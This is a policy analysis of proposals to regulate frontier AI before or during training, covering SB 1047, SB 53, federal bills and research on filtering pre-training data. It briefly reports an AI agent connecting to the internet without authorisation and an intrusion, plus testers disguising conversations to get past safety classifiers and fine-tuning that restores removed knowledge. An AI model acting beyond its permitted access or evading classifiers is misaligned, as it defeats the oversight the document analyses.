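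In April the California Legislature made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a model had to be weaker on the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another exempt model. A company that claimed the exemption in good faith but turned out to be wrong could report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it complied with the other duties. The forecasts of ability would have come from companies that considered their models unremarkable, as in the EU's procedure for contesting a classification.

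Amendments from June removed the exemption, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to write the protocol before training and give the Division a copy. It still required a certificate under penalty of perjury, but the California Legislature's July text allowed a developer to send it up to 30 days after release. The move from training to release therefore began within SB 1047, before its veto.

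The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped the Division and the references to perjury. Before a developer began to train a covered model, it had to:

- take reasonable cybersecurity measures, including against sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down the training run promptly, along with every copy of the model under its control;
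- write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown;
- make senior staff responsible for seeing that employees and contractors followed the protocol;
- publish the protocol with any necessary redactions, send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General, and provide the full version on request;
- take reasonable care over other measures to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

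The Attorney General would have learned fairly little about any particular training run. The protocol had to describe tests and safeguards, but the bill did not require companies to report the run's size, start date or training data. A company whose protocol already covered its next model might have had nothing new to send.

Cloud companies would have known more, because anyone operating a large computing cluster would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether they intended to train one. The operator would have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. But officials would have needed some reason to ask, and the records would not have covered developers that trained on their own chips.

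### Internal use, cost and incidents in the final bill

The final text covered more internal use. Before a company used a model for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. Within 30 days of first using the model this way, it had to send the Attorney General a signed statement describing the possible harms and the risk that its protocol would not prevent them. The July text had tied this statement to commercial or public availability.

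Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from 1 June to 30 June, as in the earlier example, and its engineers start using the model to write software on 15 July. The company would need a protocol before 1 June, and its statement would be due by 14 August, even if it never sold the model. If the engineers used a checkpoint while training continued, the statement could be due before training ended.

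The final bill covered such a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The run in the example takes about 83 million chip-hours. It would cost $167 million at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, but the bill would no longer cover it if the price fell below $1.20. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have covered fewer models even if companies kept training models of the same size.

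Earlier versions accounted for more efficient training. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it would be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26. This would probably have included the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer operations. But the Senate committee thought the test was unclear because nobody had settled who would choose the benchmarks. A standard fixed at 2024 performance would also, over time, cover models further and further behind the frontier.

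Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a covered model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition made no exception for tests. If OpenAI's Internal Model 1 was large and expensive enough to be covered, the company might have had to report within days of noticing that an agent had reached the internet in May 2026. OpenAI could have argued that an unauthorised connection fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

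### Objections to duties that start before a model exists

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the March version put developers in "a perpetual catch-22". The coalition argued that the bill required a safety determination before training, but a company had to train a model before it could run the tests that would show whether it was safe.

The Senate committee replied that the bill only required a company to decide whether it could make the determination, and that most developers probably couldn't. Those developers could still train the model with the extra precautions. This answers the claim that the bill would have stopped frontier training. It also suggests that the certificate would have been of little use for the models that mattered most, since a company could honestly sign it mainly for a model clearly weaker than existing ones.

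In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) made a more practical version of the same complaint in a letter to the legislature. It wrote that a frontier training run may last several months, so a company can't specify every test in reproducible detail before the run starts. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product. It feared that officials would write today's poor practices into law or be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

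Anthropic still wanted companies to publish protocols. It opposed "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for an inadequate protocol when nobody had suffered harm. It proposed that the state punish companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court could consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

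The legislature accepted much of this. It dropped the Division from the bill and limited civil penalties for developers' safety violations to cases of actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. In the example, at $2 a chip-hour, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $17 million. The Attorney General could also seek a court order against a company that broke the rules. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but that its audit rules and the role of the state's Government Operations Agency still raised concerns about enforcement before any harm had occurred.

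Liability after a disaster gives a company a good reason to be careful, but it can't replace early notice as a way for officials to learn which models exist and get time to prepare.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to SB 1047 on principle in a letter to Wiener. It argued that American technology companies had succeeded because they could do research and development largely free of regulation until they offered a product to the public. SB 1047 would apply even to a developer that never sold its model. The firm also warned that developers might leave California while Chinese companies were catching up.

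The letter also complained that companies would have to swear to the risks of their products before selling them, but the July text allowed them to wait until after release. The letter's stronger objection was that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk in the certificates, and that officials would learn less from a long defensive list than from a short candid one. This would be a problem for any compulsory forecast of a model's dangers, whenever it was due.

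The Hugging Face intrusion weakens the case for leaving development unregulated and justifies some oversight before release, though it doesn't show that SB 1047's rules would have worked.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and compute, but not to duties before training as such. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law aimed only at large ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

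Newsom also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, regardless of whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that companies must adopt safety protocols, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

This reasoning favours later duties, though Newsom never said so. During training, a developer may not know which hospitals or banks will use the model, or what data they will give it. A law that depended on those facts could apply only once somebody put the model to use. Such a law would suit ordinary consumer risks better than theft or loss of control during development.

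### SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025, eight months after the federal order ended. Its stated intent is "to create more transparency", but it recognises that safety also depends on developers taking due care. It did not replace the federal duty to report planned runs.

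SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. This definition only determines who must obey the rest of the law, which does not require a company to tell anyone that a training run has begun.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model it releases. Smaller companies that exceed only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report. The law sets no particular standard for the content, but a company must explain whether and how it assesses and reduces risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

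Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office. These summaries are the main way the state might learn of an unreleased model when nothing has gone wrong.

Assuming the company in the example had enough revenue to count as a large developer, it would send the state nothing on 1 June. If it sent its summaries at the end of each quarter, the one due on 30 September might cover the risks from its engineers' use of the model from 15 July. It would also publish a transparency report if it released the model. Under SB 1047, the company would have sent the state a statement about that particular model by 14 August.

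Quarterly summaries can easily miss short periods of internal use. If summaries are 13 weeks apart and internal use starts at a random point between two of them, a six-week period (the minimum for Mythos Preview) would include a summary a little under half the time. Even then, the summary might discuss internal risks in general without describing the new model.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". The law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The evidence should help lawmakers write better rules. But lawmakers will learn less about what happens during training from a law that collects most of its evidence at release. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare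 for AI that fully automates AI research.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, similarly required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois adopted a similar law in 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether that law imposes any separate duty before training ends.

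### The federal texts of 2026

Of the approaches Congress has considered for overseeing frontier models, the AI Incident Reporting Act may come closest to early notice, though it doesn't mention training plans. The bill, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

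Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company might have to report a dangerous ability it found in a checkpoint halfway through training. Commerce would decide which models the duty covered, so it could exclude unfinished ones. If the bill had been law in May 2026 and had covered OpenAI's research models, a report about the agent that reached the internet on 26 May could have been due by early June, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

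The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which draws on the sponsors' summary, the bill again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by rule. Large developers would publish a safety framework and report incidents to Commerce, and the very largest would hire licensed outside organisations to assess their governance, monitoring and precautions.

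Those assessments would be ongoing, so an assessor could come across a model that is still in training. It's unclear whether the assessor would have to tell the government. The framework must cover how the company protects model weights, which matters before release, but Restrepo does not mention any notice of a planned training run.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a stronger power for the government, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Companies would also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

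A duty about design would affect choices companies make before and during training. But nobody has published the bill's text, and the reported terms do not include telling the government about those choices. Officials could block a release only if they knew it was coming. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, which could give officials that knowledge if the final bill required this work early enough.

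A separate bill from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford would have the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The terms of another bill, from Schatz and Senator Mark Warner, are unconfirmed.

Politico made Anthropic's own draft bill public in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Commerce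 could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use.

The draft resembles Anthropic's position in 2024, which was that the state should act before harm only in narrow cases, such as an imminent catastrophe. A power to suspend "use" might cover internal use, but it is not clear that it would cover training. The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model's development under the same framework. The timing is generous too, because the 72 hours would start only when an assessment ended, even if the evaluators saw the danger in the second week of a six-week assessment.

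Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has instead proposed requiring companies to tell Washington how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These reports could reveal a good deal about training while it was under way, but only if they were frequent. A yearly report would reach officials after many of the models it described were already on sale.

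The table summarises the reported terms. "Unconfirmed" marks points that the available accounts leave open.

| Text | Does a duty arise before training ends? | What must companies disclose? | What could the government then do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Possibly, if Commerce includes unfinished models | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents, within seven days of discovery | Commerce would alert congressional leaders to the worst incidents within 48 hours; other powers unconfirmed |
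| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No known notice of training; whether other duties apply during training is unconfirmed | A published safety framework and incident reports | Commerce would set minimum requirements and license outside assessors; power to stop a model unconfirmed |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care over design; no known notice | Unconfirmed | Block a release, subject to challenge in court |
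| Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford bill | Unconfirmed | Disclosures by certain AI companies; details unconfirmed | The FTC would enforce the duty |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's draft | No known notice; an assessment might take place during training | Outside evaluators would report imminent catastrophic risks | Commerce could ask a judge to suspend release or use |
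| Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal | Unconfirmed | How companies use AI to develop new models | Unconfirmed |

### Why drafters preferred release

Release is a convenient time to require a report. The company has a finished model and test results by then, and it often publishes a system card anyway, so a compulsory report adds little work. The release is also public, so an enforcement agency can compare the company's statements with the product, whereas it might not know about a training run that the company failed to report.

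Imposing the duty at release also lets legislators avoid some of the arguments that surrounded SB 1047. Officials do not have to judge a model that is still in training, and companies do not have to make promises about a model they have not built. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave legislators an obvious reason to try a milder bill, though his stated objections would also have applied to a compute threshold at release.

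Safety advocates reply that companies have too much freedom to decide what outsiders learn and when. The Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The Senate committee quoted a Center for a New American Security report warning that if governments wait for concrete harm before regulating frontier AI, they will almost certainly be too late. The Next Web reported that safety advocates also criticized Anthropic's draft in 2026, calling it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

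The events of that year support part of this criticism, since a power to block releases would have made no difference to Internal Model 1. Such a power could still be valuable for a model that would help the public make weapons, but the government would have to rely on other rules for everything that happens inside the company.

One proposal would require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to help build its successor. The duty would apply before the successor's training starts, but there would already be a model to test. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new AI regulation, finds this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. The final version of SB 1047 would have required something similar, since its duty applied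 before a developer used a model for anything beyond training or evaluating it, which would include building another model. It left the company to decide whether the model was safe enough, under a duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

Most of the industry's objections were to certificates, prescribed tests and penalties. These objections are much weaker against a short notice that gives only the planned compute and dates. The main remaining objection is that the notice could leak. Andreessen Horowitz feared that competitors could obtain companies' reports through a public records request, and the final SB 1047 exempted the protocols and audit reports from California's public records law. A similar exemption could protect a notice from such requests, though not from hackers.

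## Design choices that an authority could influence only during training

Early notice gives an authority more influence over the training data than over other design choices. A company can filter out dangerous material cheaply before pre-training, but if it decides to do so later, it may have to repeat much of the run. It can change most other design choices after training, but by then someone may have stolen the weights or misused the model. Government testers have helped companies improve their safeguards around the time of release. No known public account shows an AI safety authority using early notice to change a training run.

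### When each choice becomes fixed

| Choice | When it becomes fixed | Cost of changing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the company filters out | Mostly before pre-training | Repeating some or all of the run; removing the knowledge afterwards is cheaper but easy to undo |
| Which behaviour post-training rewards | After pre-training | Repeating post-training from a saved checkpoint |
| How well the company secures the weights | Before the first checkpoint worth stealing | Better security is possible at any time, but can't recover a stolen copy |
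| When the company tests checkpoints | As each stage of training passes | A late test costs little, but staff may already have used the model |
| Whether the company publishes the weights | At release | Nothing before release; afterwards nobody can recall the copies |

Suppose the company in the earlier example starts its 49-day run on 1 June, and an official objects to the training data on 3 July, the latest of the possible EU deadlines. Starting again would waste 32 days of work by 16,000 chips, or about 12 million chip-hours, which would cost about $25 million at a hypothetical $2 an hour. The month's delay might matter more to the company than the money. An objection on 16 March would have avoided both the expense and the delay. Instead of starting again, the company could continue the run and filter only the remaining text. This might help because developers often save specialised material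 for the end of pre-training, but the model would keep much of what it had already learned.

Post-training is easier to redo than pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers trained two further models from one pre-trained checkpoint, one for general ability and one for safety, and then combined what the two had learned. If an official had objected to the safety training, the developers could have repeated that part and kept the rest. Redoing post-training takes longer as companies do more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning added 20 per cent to the total for the company in the example, repeating it would take about ten days.

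A company that plans to publish a model's weights has more reason to filter its training data, because anyone who downloads the model can remove safeguards added later. Officials who learned of the plan only at the end of training could still object to publication, but it would be too late to ask the company to train a model that was safer to publish.

### An experiment with filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text about biological threats stays ignorant of them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged each document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats.

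The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens, a small model trained on examples labelled by experts reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

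On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores slightly more. The filtered models did no worse overall on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading.

Filtering did much better than the post-training safeguards when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, as anyone with a copy of the weights could. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but had no such effect on the filtered models. A company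 adapting a published model for innocent purposes could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips. If the work grew in proportion to the amount of text, filtering the example company's 15 trillion tokens would take its 16,000 chips about five hours.

The experiment was limited to models that were small and weak by 2025 standards, and to questions that tested factual knowledge rather than a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. A filtered model could still answer if the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may find the information its developer removed from the training data. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage.

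Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and warns that filters for very large datasets can be expensive and make mistakes. Filtering would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because a model's hacking skills overlap heavily with the programming skills its developer wants.

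### Later results

Three studies from 2026 support the idea of acting during pre-training, but disagree about how much protection it gives.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. When they removed only the relevant words, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which answers the worry that a model must know about a danger to avoid it.

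In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training in addition to filtering the data. To restore that knowledge in a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the data. The largest models became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this took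 at most 20 hours on a single chip and cost about $80.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. The two papers are broadly consistent, because a safeguard ten times as resistant as one that costs a few dollars to remove is still cheap to remove. The $100 estimate applies to an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the harder part, and note that the question set and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to create. It is unknown how much text an attacker needs. The obstacle is smaller for proteins, since the researchers took their sequences from an existing database.

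Filtering is therefore cheap enough for officials to ask about before every large run, but it wouldn't justify publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. It matters less for a model that stays on the company's servers, where outsiders can't freely fine-tune it unless they steal the weights. Filtering also makes such a model less useful to biologists, who would like to use the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without that knowledge and letting trusted users connect the model to a separate database.

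### What testing near release has changed

Government testing provides the best available evidence of how companies respond when officials find problems. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their voluntary work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that, combined with a way of misleading the agent, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but did this testing on the released version.

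From May to August 2025, the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams spoke about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a larger change. After testers found a general way to disguise harmful conversations so that they got past its classifiers, Anthropic restructured its whole system of safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that method. Anthropic also says the institutes had access at various stages of development.

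The companies chose what to include in these accounts, and their partners had reasons to agree. NIST (2025), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. Still, the accounts describe specific faults and repairs, and are unlikely to be largely wrong.

All the repairs described in the two accounts were to products, monitoring and classifiers around the model. Neither account mentions a change to pre-training data or to the model's basic design. That may partly reflect what the institutes were asked to test, but in most cases it would have been too late to make such changes anyway.

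Testers often had very little time to examine models before launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects figures from developers' system cards. The British institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its September 2025 launch. It had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI sometimes gave testers less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

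Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a developer may change the model so much in that time that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Longer tests would find more faults in the safeguards, but they would not give officials a say over the training data, because pre-training would have ended well before testing began.

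American officials seem to have accepted this trade-off. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the order invites companies to discuss whether a model under development is advanced enough for government review, and then to provide access for up to 30 days before release. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible instead of early-stage ones. Tests of a nearly finished model are more accurate. The framework also excludes open models, for which filtering matters most.

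When access is voluntary, companies may also not provide it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

### How a notice could lead to influence

An official who learns of a planned run can ask what the company is filtering out of its training data and how it knows the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers mention filtering, but none publishes precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or whether the removal succeeded. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, but defers filters tailored to particular harms. A company that told officials only that it "filtered harmful content" could mean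 filters like these or one like the *Deep Ignorance* filter. Asking may be useful even if officials do nothing with the answer, because a company that hasn't checked its filter may check it before replying.

An authority can publish guidance before any notice arrives, so the guidance can reach companies that officials have never heard of. Officials who have received a detailed report can give more specific guidance. Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who received a report about new cyber or biological capabilities could propose further tests or precautions.

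Officials and a company could also agree on test dates before training starts. This would help a small office plan its work, and the company would find it harder to skip a test it had agreed to than one it had only considered. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version that a legislature would have to impose. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint (a short code that identifies the exact weights without revealing them). Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, which would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

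Training could continue in the meantime. annawang considered blocking the next stage of training too, but thought this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. The hash also prevents the developer from later testing one version and claiming that it had been using another.

Formal conditions would be even stronger. *Certified Safe* describes an approval scheme in which the regulator would verify agreed safety and security measures before authorising the training run. Both the EU and the United States would need a new law to adopt such a scheme.

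A warning that the Commission would keep the finished model off the EU market is most persuasive before training, when the company can still comply cheaply. Filtering the data in March would take the company in the example a few hours of computing. Retraining the finished model on filtered data would cost about $38 million at $2 a chip-hour, and officials might hesitate to demand it, particularly if customers were waiting. But the warning must be credible, and a company could reply that its classifiers were enough, because the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks but does not specifically require them to filter their data.

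American officials have influenced a release without any such law. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners, with officials approving access customer by customer. The government could presumably make requests about training too, if it knew about the run in time.

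### Objections

A notice that gives only a compute figure reveals none of the five choices in the table. For example, the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, so the usual formula gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each. The EU's notice requires the figure to be rounded to two significant digits, and including the compute used for filtering would not change the rounded figure.

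A notice about post-training would need still more detail. Kolt and colleagues argue that to understand a model trained on human feedback, outsiders need detailed information about the feedback and how the developer turned it into rewards.

Officials could also favour the wrong method. An official who read *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 might have told every developer to remove whole documents. Five months later, Rathi and Radford found that removing individual words worked far better. An official might also have suggested teaching models false information about biological threats, which had looked promising in earlier work. *Deep Ignorance* found that this often increased a filtered model's score on the dangerous material. An instruction to remove all toxic text might have made models easier to trick.

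This is a good reason for officials to ask for results instead of prescribing a technique. They could ask a company to show how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a dangerous capability, and let the company choose how to increase that amount. The company would need a trained model to measure this properly, but it could test its filter on small models first, as all these researchers did.

Informal pressure is hard for outsiders to review. A company fined by the Commission can go to court, and the public can read the judgment, but if an official suggests over the phone that the company leave out some of its data, there may be no decision to challenge. A company that depends on the government for contracts or permission to release its next model may comply with a bad suggestion. Officials could also treat a favoured company more gently than its rivals.

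The American review framework shows how little the public may learn. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued in September for documents about the framework, its legal basis and the companies involved. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies may release products, without any oversight from Congress. The government calls the framework voluntary. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

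Secrecy would be harder to avoid during training, when even the model's existence may be confidential. An authority could keep a written record of each request and the company's response, and publish it with trade secrets removed once the model was on sale. If the company never released the model, a court or a parliamentary committee could read the record in private.

### Cases in which training changed

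OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Fortune (2026). This was the company's own response, and Fortune's account does not mention a request from a regulator. The pause shows that a company can interrupt a frontier training run when it sees a strong enough reason.

Privacy law provides a closer example. In June 2024 Meta postponed plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to, and it went ahead the following year. The regulator was concerned about personal data rather than dangerous capabilities, and it did not rely on a notice triggered by compute. But it objected before Meta had used the data for training, and privacy law applied directly to those data. An AI safety authority that received an early notice under the AI Act could object in time only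 if the notice arrived before the data were used, and it would have a much weaker legal basis for objecting.

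## Proposals to require a risk assessment or approval before training

Three academic proposals would require more from developers before training than the laws described so far. Kolt and colleagues would require developers to send detailed confidential reports to governments. *Certified Safe* would require them to get an agency's permission. Belfield would start by requiring only notice and might add a permission requirement later. Each proposal relies to some degree on officials being able to judge a model's risks before it exists. Developers can forecast a good deal about a planned model's general performance, but much less about its dangerous abilities.

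### Detailed reports without approval

Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive the details of a planned training run. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see test results, incidents and safeguards. The government's file on cybersecurity would include the hardware used for training, the location of each data centre and any known software vulnerabilities the company had decided to tolerate. The file on biology would list every biology-related paper, protocol and dataset in the training data.

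An official with that list could ask about specific papers before the run began, which they couldn't do with only a compute figure. But a list of unrepaired vulnerabilities would also help a thief. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different parts of a report to different agencies and protecting each part as carefully as developers protect their own secrets. Competitors that contributed their own reports would see some reports with the company's name removed, though they might guess the name from the tests described.

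A legal duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose protecting companies from liability arising from their reports, while penalising false reports. If the scheme were voluntary, companies could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for reporting in good faith.

The scheme covers upcoming training runs but leaves the deadline open. The deadline might be set at a number of days before release, which would be too late to influence the training data. Officials who disliked what they read could propose more tests or precautions, but the company could train without their approval.

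### Permission to train

*Certified Safe* adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify aircraft designs. A company planning a run of more than 10^26 FLOP would apply to a new federal agency, which could also include slightly smaller runs or unusual designs. A board of agency officials and independent experts would judge the application, which has five parts:

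- a full description of the model, its training data and its planned uses;
- a training timeline, with the number of operations for each stage;
- predicted test scores at various checkpoints, each with a tolerance range;
- safety measures strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the company expects;
- the data centres involved and their security.

In such an application, the company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 120,000 chips might allot 10^26 FLOP to pre-training and 2 × 10^25 to reinforcement learning. It might plan to save a checkpoint for testing every 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about every five days. The predictions would still apply if a hardware failure stopped the run for a week, because the timeline is measured in operations.

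The company might predict that the model would solve 30 to 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at the second checkpoint, a third of the way through training. If the model solved 45 per cent, the company would have to revise its later predictions. If the new predictions were much higher, the company would also have to strengthen security and safety measures. The board could pause the run if the model already matched the best in the world and was likely to improve substantially. It could also pause the run if it would probably have refused permission at the start based on the revised predictions.

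Companies would have a sensible incentive to predict accurately, since predicting too much means paying for security they don't need and predicting too little risks a pause. A wide tolerance range weakens that incentive, and *Certified Safe* would accept wide ranges for particularly novel models, for which predictions are most likely to be wrong.

Release would need a second approval. The agency and company would agree on its conditions while the model trained, which, according to the proposal, is likely to take several months. In the example, they would have 29 days.

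### From notice to approval

In September 2024, Belfield proposed introducing the duties in stages as models became more capable. Companies would first have to notify a regulator of a training run, later submit a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe), and perhaps eventually get approval. Independent assessors could comment on the safety case. At the approval stage, a run should go ahead only if regulators were convinced that its risks were low enough.

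| Proposal | What the company would send before training | What would happen if the authority was not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Architecture, compute, data, training objectives and techniques; deadline undecided | Officials could propose more tests or precautions |
| *Certified Safe* | The five-part application | The company could not start; the board could also pause a run under way |
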